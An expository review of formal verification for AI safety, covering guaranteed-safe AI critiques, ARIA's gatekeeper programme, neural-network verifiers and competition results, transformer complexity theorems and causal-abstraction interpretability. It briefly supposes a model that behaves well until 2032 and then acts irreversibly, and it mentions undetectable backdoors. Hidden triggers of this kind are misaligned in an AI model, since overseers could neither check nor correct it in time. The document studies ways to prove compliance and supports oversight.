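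Andrew Dickson makes this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He notes that engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Proofs about biology would be even harder. He thinks proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating a human body for years, but in 2022 the most advanced simulation of a living cell covered only 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal one. He adds that the necessary measurements of the body don't exist, and that AI capable of closing these gaps would probably arrive too late to help.

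A commenter on Dickson's post replies that Dickson attacks a harder problem than the one Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Their proposals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a machine can compare a sequence with a list without simulating a human body. The reply is fair for sequences on the list, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that are missing from it. Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage from their paper, about bounding the risk of harmful applications in general.

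Dickson assumes the approach promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out in another comment that the specification may itself set a tolerable probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description but doesn't answer his main objection, because a bound of one in a million is only as reliable as the world model used to derive it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, raises a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality, and he would rather ask directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had already partly answered this by arguing that any argument for safety assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The assumptions can still be false,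 but people can test them, and a monitor can check them while the system runs and switch to a simpler backup if they fail.

It makes sense to monitor the assumptions behind a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while they do. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published defence of the approach, seems mistaken in calling such monitoring pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee.

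Another comment on the same post asks the harder question of how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible behaviours wide enough to include everything a person might actually do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way and requiring the verifier to establish safety for every behaviour in the set. But people can do harmful things in response to almost any message. If the set includes all of those responses, hardly any message can be proved safe, and a narrower set might leave out the response that matters. For this reason, the approach seems to me to stop working for a rule like "do not deceive the user".

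Dickson also doubts that outsiders could use such proofs, because a person who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether it applies to the one they are talking to. Defenders of the approach accept that this needs solving. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026 for a British research programme, lists it as an open problem and mentions cryptographic methods that might help.

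That programme has been the main attempt to put the approach into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set it up under David Dalrymple to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the planned machine-learning phase because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration had become a formally verified firewall. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to general tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and has made cybersecurity the initial focus.

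The programme has moved towards software, which has exact rules. Critics of world models agree that proof works there, but the stated reasons for the move were fast progress in AI and slow progress in diplomacy, not the critics' objections. As a precedent, Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. She also expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

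Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software too, but doubts that it can replace general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-specified programs at what it does best, so we would still have to deal with the risks of the learned part.

Another approach uses a reading of the network's internals to write a program that replaces the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that analyzes a small network trained to add numbers and writes a Python program that does the same. His team then proved in a verification language called Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. The interpretation doesn't have to be faithful to the network if people run the program instead. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and a rule like "do not deceive the user" would still have no specification to prove.

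### When the internals matter

Alglave and Cousot consider a guard that decides whether to allow an action based on certain observations. A sound guard may allow the action only if it would be acceptable in every possible situation that fits those observations. They prove that such a guard can allow all the acceptable actions, and only those, exactly when no two situations that give the same observations call for opposite decisions. Their theorem concerns observations of the outside world, but the same reasoning applies if the situation includes the network's activations.

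A guard can check whether quotation marks match from the text alone. To check for collisions, it needs the positions and speeds of the vehicles and a model of how they move. Neither check requires interpreting the network's activations. This kind of check is enough whenever a violation shows in the output or its predicted effects and the checker can reliably determine whether there is one before any harm is done.

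An honest mistake and a lie can have the same text and the same effect on the reader. A guard that checks only the text and its effect must either block both or allow both. Blocking both may be acceptable, but it replaces the rule "do not lie" with the stricter rule "say nothing false", which requires a way to check facts. Enforcing the original rule requires examining something that differs between the two cases, and that difference is inside the network.

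Proving compliance requires a single reliable predicate on the activations. A full logical reading, in which every intermediate activation is a statement and the statements follow from one another, is necessary only if the proof is supposed to use the network's own steps as its steps of inference.

When nobody can check outputs in time, as with a model that behaves well until 2032 and then does something irreversible, compliance has to be proved in advance. If the rule concerns only inputs and outputs, a solver could in principle prove compliance from the raw weights. Interpreting the network's internals would then be optional, and useful only if it reduced the computation needed for the proof.

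## Can a network's computation be written as logic, and at what cost?

A network's equations, with the weights filled in, already form a set of logical constraints. Writing the constraints down is easy, but working out what they entail can take a great deal of computation. The work can double with each extra neuron, and the general problem is provably intractable for transformers that accept text of any length. An example small enough to do by hand shows where this work comes from.

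### A proof about two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), so each neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z. The rule is that y must be at most 1 for every permitted input.

Each neuron translates directly into logic. If z₁ stands for x₁ + x₂ − 1, the first neuron becomes

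(z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0) or (z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁).

A similar line describes the second neuron. Once we add the input limits, the equation for y and the negated rule, y > 1, a solver can look for a counterexample. The formula has one "or" per neuron and is hardly longer than a description of the network.

The way to look for a proof that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the rule. The first neuron reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the second only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so they can't both reach 1 on the same input. Interval arithmetic misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

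Splitting the problem by which neurons are on recovers it:

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| on | on | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

Fixing a pattern removes the "or" and leaves only linear expressions, which are easy to bound. In the last row, x₂ cancels out. Every input falls under one of the four patterns, so y never exceeds 1.

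### How the cases multiply

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ on/off patterns. A network of 300 neurons, small by any modern standard, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many of those patterns never occur. In the example, the inputs form a square, and each neuron switches on or off along one of the square's diagonals, which divide it into four triangles. More generally, n straight lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, so a single layer of 300 neurons with two inputs can produce at most 45,151 patterns. But this maximum grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a language model has thousands of numbers per token.

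No known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a given rule is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in all cases would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted fast methods for decades. Here, the difficulty is in finding an on/off pattern of the network's units that allows a violation. Once a pattern is given, the network reduces to linear conditions, and standard software can quickly determine whether any input that produces that pattern breaks the rule.

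ReLU networks can also encode logic puzzles. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test problems made this way from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list comes out true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" then corresponds to a neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A correct assignment is one for which these neurons sum to 0. To rule out intermediate inputs such as ½, a second output can add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every variable x, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind would be fast on every 3-SAT problem. (The test set has a more modest purpose. It contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and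 a wrong answer exposes a bug in the verifier.)

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Practical verifiers try to avoid most of the cases. They begin with linear bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. In the two-neuron network this gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ x₁ + ½, which is at most 1½. This is tighter than the interval bound of 2 because the bounds are now expressions in the inputs, so x₂ can cancel, but it still doesn't prove the rule.

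The verifier then splits on one neuron and recomputes the bounds, which is called branch and bound. If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split on h₂. If h₁ is on, the bound is still 1½, so the verifier splits on h₂ and gets a bound of 1 in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of the four in the full table. The saving grows with more neurons, because finishing a case with 200 neurons still undecided avoids checking up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns individually.

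In exact arithmetic the procedure is sound, because the lines enclose the function. It is also complete for ReLU networks, because splitting on every neuron leaves only linear conditions, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

Kaulen and colleagues say the best tools have converged on this combination, running on graphics processors (GPUs). The most successful, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025, but they still describe verification as slow. Their addition to the tool discards parts of a case that the constraints have already settled. They say it cut the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

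### What current verifiers can prove

α,β-CROWN came first again in the latest contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems covering 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In the main track of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

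Some of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice given in certain flight situations meets stated conditions |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | Every vector near a sentence's vector gets the right label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to the pixels leave the label of an image unchanged |
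| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The same, for larger images |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | The same, for anything from one pixel to all of them |

VGGNet16 is large for this field, though OpenAI's open model has about 850 times as many weights. Each proof about VGGNet16 covers only tiny changes to one picture, so it doesn't establish how the network behaves on other pictures. Most of the image benchmarks are local in this sense, and one allows a camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. The ACAS Xu properties are closer to a compliance rule because they cover whole ranges of flight situations, but those networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs.

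SafeNLP is the benchmark most like a rule for a language model, and it supplies nearly a third of the problems in the 2026 main track. Half of it concerns the European Union's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human. Its designers collected sentences in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and generated variants with misspellings, different words or different phrasing. A language model turned each variant into a vector. For each sentence, the designers then found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the vectors of all its variants. The verifier must prove that a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies every point in that box as such a question.

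A successful proof covers infinitely many vectors but not every way of asking the question. Most points inside a box correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside every box. The proof also doesn't cover the model that produces the vectors or the chatbot that must give the honest answer.

Until recently, the competition's specification format could not express conditions on several runs of one network. The 2026 version can, which allows rules like "the applicant's sex must not affect the decision". Two of the new benchmarks apply such conditions to the aircraft networks, and one of these checks whether the networks' output moves in a consistent direction as an input rises.

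### Why transformers are harder

A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier knows whether it is on, but attention doesn't simplify in this way. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) traces the difficulty to the multiplication of activations by each other, which produces attention scores, and to softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials to produce weights that add up to 1.

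Suppose an attention head takes a weighted average of three tokens with values 1, 0 and −1, and the verifier knows only that each token's score is between 0 and 1. If it bounds each weight separately, the first is at most 0.58 and the third is at least 0.16, so the output is at most 0.42. But the two weights can't reach these bounds together, because the first requires the middle token's score to be 0 and the second requires it to be 1. The true maximum is about 0.36. In a network with many heads and layers, these gaps can accumulate until the final bound is useless.

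Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to remove the slack in this step. They prove that the exact maximum occurs where every score takes either its highest or its lowest value. Once the tokens are sorted by the values they carry, the number of combinations to check is only about the number of tokens. No sound method that uses only the range of each score can give a tighter bound, so any further improvement has to come from tracking how the scores depend on one another. In tests on small attention models that classify images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, the method certified significantly more cases than earlier methods.

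The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. OpenAI's larger open model has more than 1.5 million times as many weights as these transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that verifying transformers is still largely out of reach.

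### Rounding errors and verifier bugs

A rule proved in exact arithmetic can still fail in the rounded arithmetic of a real chip. In bfloat16, a format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0 if the chip works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. A network that computed this sum would always output 1 in exact arithmetic. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that its output is above ½, even though the running program might output 0.

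In the two-neuron network, y is exactly 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so any upward rounding there would break a rule that the exact proof established. One remedy is to prove a stricter rule, with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. Another is to include rounding in the verifier's bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this on ordinary processors, according to its developers.

Borderline cases are common in practice. In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples broke the rule on one machine but not on another, so they scored the contest twice. One scoring required each counterexample to break the rule exactly in their own test environment, and the other accepted a shortfall of up to a millionth. Allowing the shortfall turned 433 verdicts that a property held from correct to incorrect. SobolBox, which searches for violations but doesn't soundly rule them out, produced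 382 of them. But 19 came from NNV, 18 from CORA and 12 from NeuralSAT.

Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing a tolerance changes the question, because a rule that holds exactly can fail under looser conditions. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers computed the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If that output broke the rule only when a tolerance of one ten-thousandth was allowed, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not be used to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline verdicts will still depend on the machine under any such convention.

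Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives 10 for a correct one. It includes networks with hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims a proof for one of them almost certainly has a bug. Claude Code, an AI system, largely wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Nobody should rely on a proof of compliance from code that nobody has read closely. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

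### Transformers as formulas about text

A language model takes texts of varying length as input, so a translation into logic should be able to describe such texts. Linear temporal logic can do this. Its basic statements have the form Qₐ, meaning that the symbol at the current position is a. It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that refer to other positions. Yφ means that φ was true at the previous position, and Pφ means that φ was true at some earlier position. Hφ means that φ is true at the current position and every earlier one. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") means that ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. Similar operators refer to later positions.

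Bergsträßer and colleagues illustrate the notation with (ab)⁺, the set of texts that repeat "ab" one or more times. A text belongs to the set if, at its last position,

Q_b ∧ H(Q_b → Y Qₐ) ∧ H((Qₐ ∧ Y⊤) → Y Q_b).

The symbol ⊤ is always true, so Y⊤ means that there is a previous position. The formula is true when the last letter is b, every b comes right after an a, and every a comes right after a b unless it is the first letter. For example, "abab" satisfies the formula, but "abb" doesn't because its last b comes right after another b.

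The quotation-mark rule can also be written in this logic. Let d be the double mark and s the single one. The formula (¬Q_s) S Q_d is true where a double mark occurred earlier and no single mark has occurred since. If the string contains no nested quotations, this means a double mark is needed to close the quotation.

Boolean RASP, a small programming language, connects such formulas to attention. A program in it defines a series of true-or-false properties of each position. It can build a new property from existing ones at the same position, or it can use an attention operation to fetch information from elsewhere. For the quotation marks, one attention operation is enough:

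D(i) := ▶ⱼ [ j < i, Q_s(j) ∨ Q_d(j) ] Q_d(j) : 0.

The operation selects the rightmost (▶) position j before i that holds a quotation mark and returns whether that mark is double. If there is no such position, it returns the 0 after the colon. This is close to what the attention head does in the circuit that Gao and colleagues found.

The transformers that correspond exactly to these programs use unique hard attention. At each position, a head finds the one earlier or later position with the highest score, using a fixed rule to break ties, and copies its vector. The transformer accepts a text if a final score is positive, and acceptance can stand for a decision such as "the double mark scores above the single one". Earlier researchers had shown that these transformers, Boolean RASP and linear temporal logic can all describe the same sets of texts, so every such network has an equivalent formula.

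### The size of the formula

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the formula need be at most exponentially larger than the network, whereas the previous translation was doubly exponential. Their proof relies on the fact that every number that can arise in a unique-hard-attention transformer fits in a modest number of bits, so each layer has finitely many possible vectors. For each vector, the translation can write a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the network computes that vector.

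They also use transformers that count to prove that an exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable. In one example, the text is a series of blocks such as 0000a#0001b#0010c#, continuing up to 1111, and each block contains a number, a letter and a separator. An attention operation can fetch the previous number and check that the current one is larger by 1. The shortest text that passes has 16 blocks. With 40-bit numbers, it would have over a trillion blocks, but the program would be only moderately larger.

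The full construction also checks each row of blocks against the row before. The transformer's size grows polynomially with n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. The shortest text that satisfies a temporal formula is at most exponentially longer than the formula, so any formula equivalent to this transformer must be exponentially long in n.

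The same construction shows how hard it is to answer questions about transformers. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a network accepts any text at all, and checking compliance can be the same problem. Any rule in temporal logic converts into a transformer that is only polynomially larger, so one can build a network that accepts exactly the texts that the original network accepts and the rule forbids. The original complies if this combined network accepts nothing. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The equivalence problem, deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

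NP-complete problems are intractable only if the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP is true. Mathematicians have proved that some EXPSPACE-complete problems need more than a polynomial amount of memory, so their intractability doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025 by Sälzer and colleagues on satisfiability for transformer encoders, which are transformers that read a text and return a verdict. Satisfiability, like non-emptiness, is the question of whether some input makes the network accept. Sälzer and colleagues found that, with fixed precision, this is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be guessed and checked in exponential time. Their encoders mix soft and hard attention and may use any fixed-precision information about position. In 2026, they showed that if the precision is finite but has no upper limit, verification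 becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in all cases.

### What the idealised attention leaves out

Unique hard attention copies one vector, but the heads in real language models use softmax to average many. This difference affects which texts a network can recognise. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) study transformers with soft attention, fixed precision and no positional information except that each token sees only earlier ones. They prove that these transformers can recognise exactly the sets of texts definable in temporal logic with P, "at some earlier position", as the only temporal operator.

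A network of this kind can check whether a double quotation mark has occurred, but it cannot determine, for texts of every length, which of two marks occurred most recently. It also cannot recognise (ab)⁺. Both tasks require switching back and forth between two states, whereas the logic with only P corresponds to machines that never return to a state once they have left it.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of such artificial languages and tested them on longer texts. The networks were perfect on all the languages they can handle according to the theory, and always made errors on the others, whatever the learning rate or random starting point. This is good evidence that the logical description fits trained networks, at least on artificial tasks. However, language models usually have information about position that this version of the description leaves out.

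Equivalent formulas also exist for fixed-precision softmax transformers, but the hardness result may not carry over to them. Its counters rely on heads that find the nearest earlier separator, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe a set of texts. Even with unique hard attention, if every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost, the emptiness problem falls into a class that is probably easier, though still far from practical. All these theorems also assume that the network adds its numbers in a fixed order, which real software doesn't always guarantee.

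### From the worst case to trained networks

A hardness theorem concerns the worst network in a class, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce a counter that runs up to 2^(2ⁿ). Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether training can find such compact solutions as mixed. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode large counters and might be easier to verify.

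The theorem also applies only if texts can be any length, but real language models have a maximum. If that maximum is no larger than the network itself, anyone who has a forbidden text can confirm the violation by running the network once. Deciding whether such a text exists is then in NP, like the ReLU problem. This is still hard in the worst case, but people routinely solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design, because practical cases have structure that good software can exploit.

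The competition offers some clues about whether trained networks have such structure. One benchmark rewrites networks from earlier contests so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The rewriting changes each network so that neurons that were always on or always off for the inputs in question no longer are. So the difficulty of a proof depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Another benchmark trains the same architecture in three ways, two of which aim to make verification easier. Both benchmarks suggest that developers have some control over how hard a network is to verify.

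Small trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case, but no one has shown that this holds for networks a million times larger, so there is little reason for optimism about large language models. The worst case also matters more when someone has a motive to hide a violation, as with the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues. The hardness results rule out a method that is guaranteed to be fast on every transformer, but other methods could still work on particular trained models, perhaps by verifying a small circuit or by using knowledge of the mechanism to shorten the proof.

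### A formula without the right concepts

Even if someone produced a temporal formula exactly equivalent to a language model, proving that the model complies with a rule would mean showing that the formula entails the rule, so the rule would have to be a formula too. The basic statements in these formulas are about which token is at which position. They work for the quotation-mark rule, but "do not reveal personal data" would first have to be defined in those terms. An exact translation of the network doesn't provide that definition, just as a complete list of a company's payments doesn't define fraud.

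The formula also might not show how the network reaches its decisions. Two descriptions are equivalent if they accept the same texts, even if they are otherwise very different. For example, the earlier formula defines (ab)⁺ by which letter each letter follows. If the alphabet has only a and b, the same set can be defined as the texts that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. A network that recognises the set might use either definition or neither.

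The translation by Bergsträßer and colleagues follows the network layer by layer and attaches a statement to every possible activation vector. Each statement means only that the network, given the text, computes that vector at that point. In OpenAI's larger open model, the residual stream holds 2,880 numbers per token, and at 16 bits each they could form about 10¹³⁸⁷¹ different vectors. The statements would be true and precise, but they would not group together the many vectors that might all mean that a string opened with a double quotation mark.

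## Do activation trajectories correspond to steps of a logical argument?

Experiments so far have not shown that activation trajectories correspond to steps of a logical argument, at least not in a way that would be useful in a proof. Researchers have found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, attention heads that perform recognisable parts of an inference, and trajectories whose shape varies with the form of the argument in the text. How strongly these findings support a correspondence depends on what "correspond" means.

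### What a correspondence would require

An abstraction map is a function α that takes an activation h from a specified place in the network and returns a statement α(h). Unlike an exact translation of the network into logic, it is meant to group many activation vectors under one statement. Suppose a prompt contains the rule "if the valve is open, the tank drains", the fact "the valve is open", and the question "does the tank drain?" A map might assign the rule and the fact to activations at layer 5, and "the tank drains" to an activation at layer 10.

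These labels form an argument only if the map meets four conditions. One is *validity*, which requires that whenever the network goes from one set of activations to the next, the statements assigned to the earlier activations entail the statement assigned to the later ones. The rule and the fact together entail that the tank drains, so this step would be valid.

*Control* requires later activations to change as the logic predicts when an experimenter changes an earlier one. If the experimenter replaces the activation for "the valve is open" with one for "the valve is shut", the later activations should represent no conclusion about whether the tank drains, because a tank with a shut valve may still have a leak. If they represent "the tank does not drain", the network is treating the "if" in "if the valve is open, the tank drains" as "if and only if".

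*Coverage* means that validity and control hold for every activation the network can reach on inputs in the declared domain D, not only the recorded ones.

Finally, *simplicity* means that researchers fix the map before the test, and that the map is too simple to do the reasoning itself. The activations at layer 5 may well contain the whole prompt in some form. A map that included a theorem prover could derive the conclusion from the premises in those activations and assign "the tank drains" to layer 5, even if the network had only copied the prompt up to that point.

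### What an accurate probe leaves open

The most common way to look for a statement in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether some property holds. Probes are often very accurate, but accuracy alone does not meet any of the four demands.

A toy example is a network that reads two facts, whether a valve is open (a) and whether an alarm is ringing (b), each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It copies them into two activations, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and answers "the tank drains" when h₂ is 1. In every test prompt, the alarm rings exactly when the valve is open, so the network always answers correctly. A probe that reports "the valve is open" whenever h₁ is above ½ is also always right.

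But the network's conclusion depends on the alarm, and a ringing alarm doesn't entail that the tank drains, so the step is invalid. Switching h₁ from 1 to 0 doesn't change the answer, so there is no control either. On coverage, a probe that reads h₂ would have scored just as well on these prompts but would be wrong about the valve whenever an alarm failed.

The probe on h₁ looks simple, but even a simple formula can do some of the reasoning. A probe that checks whether h₁ + h₂ is above 1½ perfectly detects "the valve is open and the alarm is ringing", but it combines the two facts itself, which the network never does.

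*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions under which part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only whether the information is present. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activation.

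### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed system, such as a network, carries out a simpler algorithm. It compares the effects of intervening on each. The running example of Geiger and colleagues is a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair ("same" or "different") also holds within the second. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate statements, B₁ ("the first two objects are the same") and B₂ ("the last two objects are the same"). The answer C is "yes" when B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false.

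A small network, adapted from theirs, does the same task on four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The sum p = h₁ + h₂ is then the size of the difference within the first pair, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

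The abstraction map sets B₁ to true when h₁ = h₂, B₂ to true when h₃ = h₄, and C to "yes" when y = 0.

On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so p and q are both 1, y is 0 and the answer is "yes". To test the map, an experimenter also runs the network on (1, 1, 1, 0), where the first pair matches, and copies h₁ and h₂ from that run into the first run. This is called an interchange intervention. Now p is 0, y is 0.01, and the answer changes to "no". The corresponding change in the algorithm, setting B₁ to true and leaving B₂ false, also gives "no".

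The general condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. One route is to change the network, run it and translate the result. The other is to make the matching change to the algorithm and run it. The diagram of these two routes commutes if they always give the same result.

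In the small network, every swap gives the right answer, across all 256 ordered pairs of the 16 possible inputs for each kind of swap. The steps are also valid, since the truth values of B₁ and B₂ determine C, and the map only compares numbers for equality. The network therefore meets all four demands on this domain, but it would fail on a wider one. If the inputs could be any numbers between 0 and 1, then the pairs (1, 0) and (0.001, 0) would both count as different, but y would be about 0.008 and the network would output "no".

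This correspondence can be harder to find in trained networks. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task and found no set of neurons that corresponded to B₁. They succeeded after rotating the layer's vector space, which gave them new coordinates that each combine many neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swapping some of the new coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Its score, the interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

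This score is rarely 100 per cent, and exceptions need to be handled differently in an explanation than in a proof. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents those two faces, which keeps the algorithm simple and may explain the wrong answer. Adding the exception to the algorithm would make it fit perfectly, though it might then explain less. A proof about the network has to use the amended algorithm, because the simple one is wrong about the input on which the network breaks the rule.

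### Almost any network fits almost any algorithm

Recoding the activations before swapping them can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes C directly from all four inputs. It also computes B₁ but doesn't use it. B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and C agree, so B₁ and C together determine B₂. Recoding the circuit's inner values, B₁ and C, as B₁ and B₂ therefore makes the circuit match the two-step algorithm, provided that an experimenter who sets B₁ may also rewrite the function that computes C. Geiger and colleagues ask whether such a circuit really carries out the algorithm.

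Philosophers have met this problem before. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive account of computation, an ordinary physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always invent a mapping from the object's states to the computation's states. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the mapping to respect cause and effect would rule this out.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may first apply any reversible function to each layer's activations, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Such a match therefore does not show that the network follows the algorithm's steps. The proof relies on conditions that they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and no two inputs may produce the same activations at any layer.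 For every possible output, each layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes what the algorithm would compute from that input, and stores the results in separate coordinates. After a swap, it sends the new combination of coordinates to an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

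The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. In their language task, the model reads a text in which one of two people gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They used openly available Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models had learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, however, the swaps matched the algorithm perfectly in models of every size whose weights were still random. On the task with two pairs of objects, a non-linear map also scored over 80 per cent on a small network with random weights.

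A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm, so the logic must have come from the map. Simplicity therefore has to be a separate requirement, because a perfect score for control is not evidence about the network if the map could have produced it.

Researchers had the same dispute earlier about how powerful a probe can be before it starts to learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but none settled the question.

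### Are linear maps safe?

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and the same experiments give this some support. As the largest Pythia model learned the naming task, the linear map's score rose at roughly the same rate as the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. The linear map therefore looks like the better measure of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

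Linearity is also an assumption about how networks store information, and it can be wrong. Some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the vector's length, so several symbols lie on top of each other. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model.

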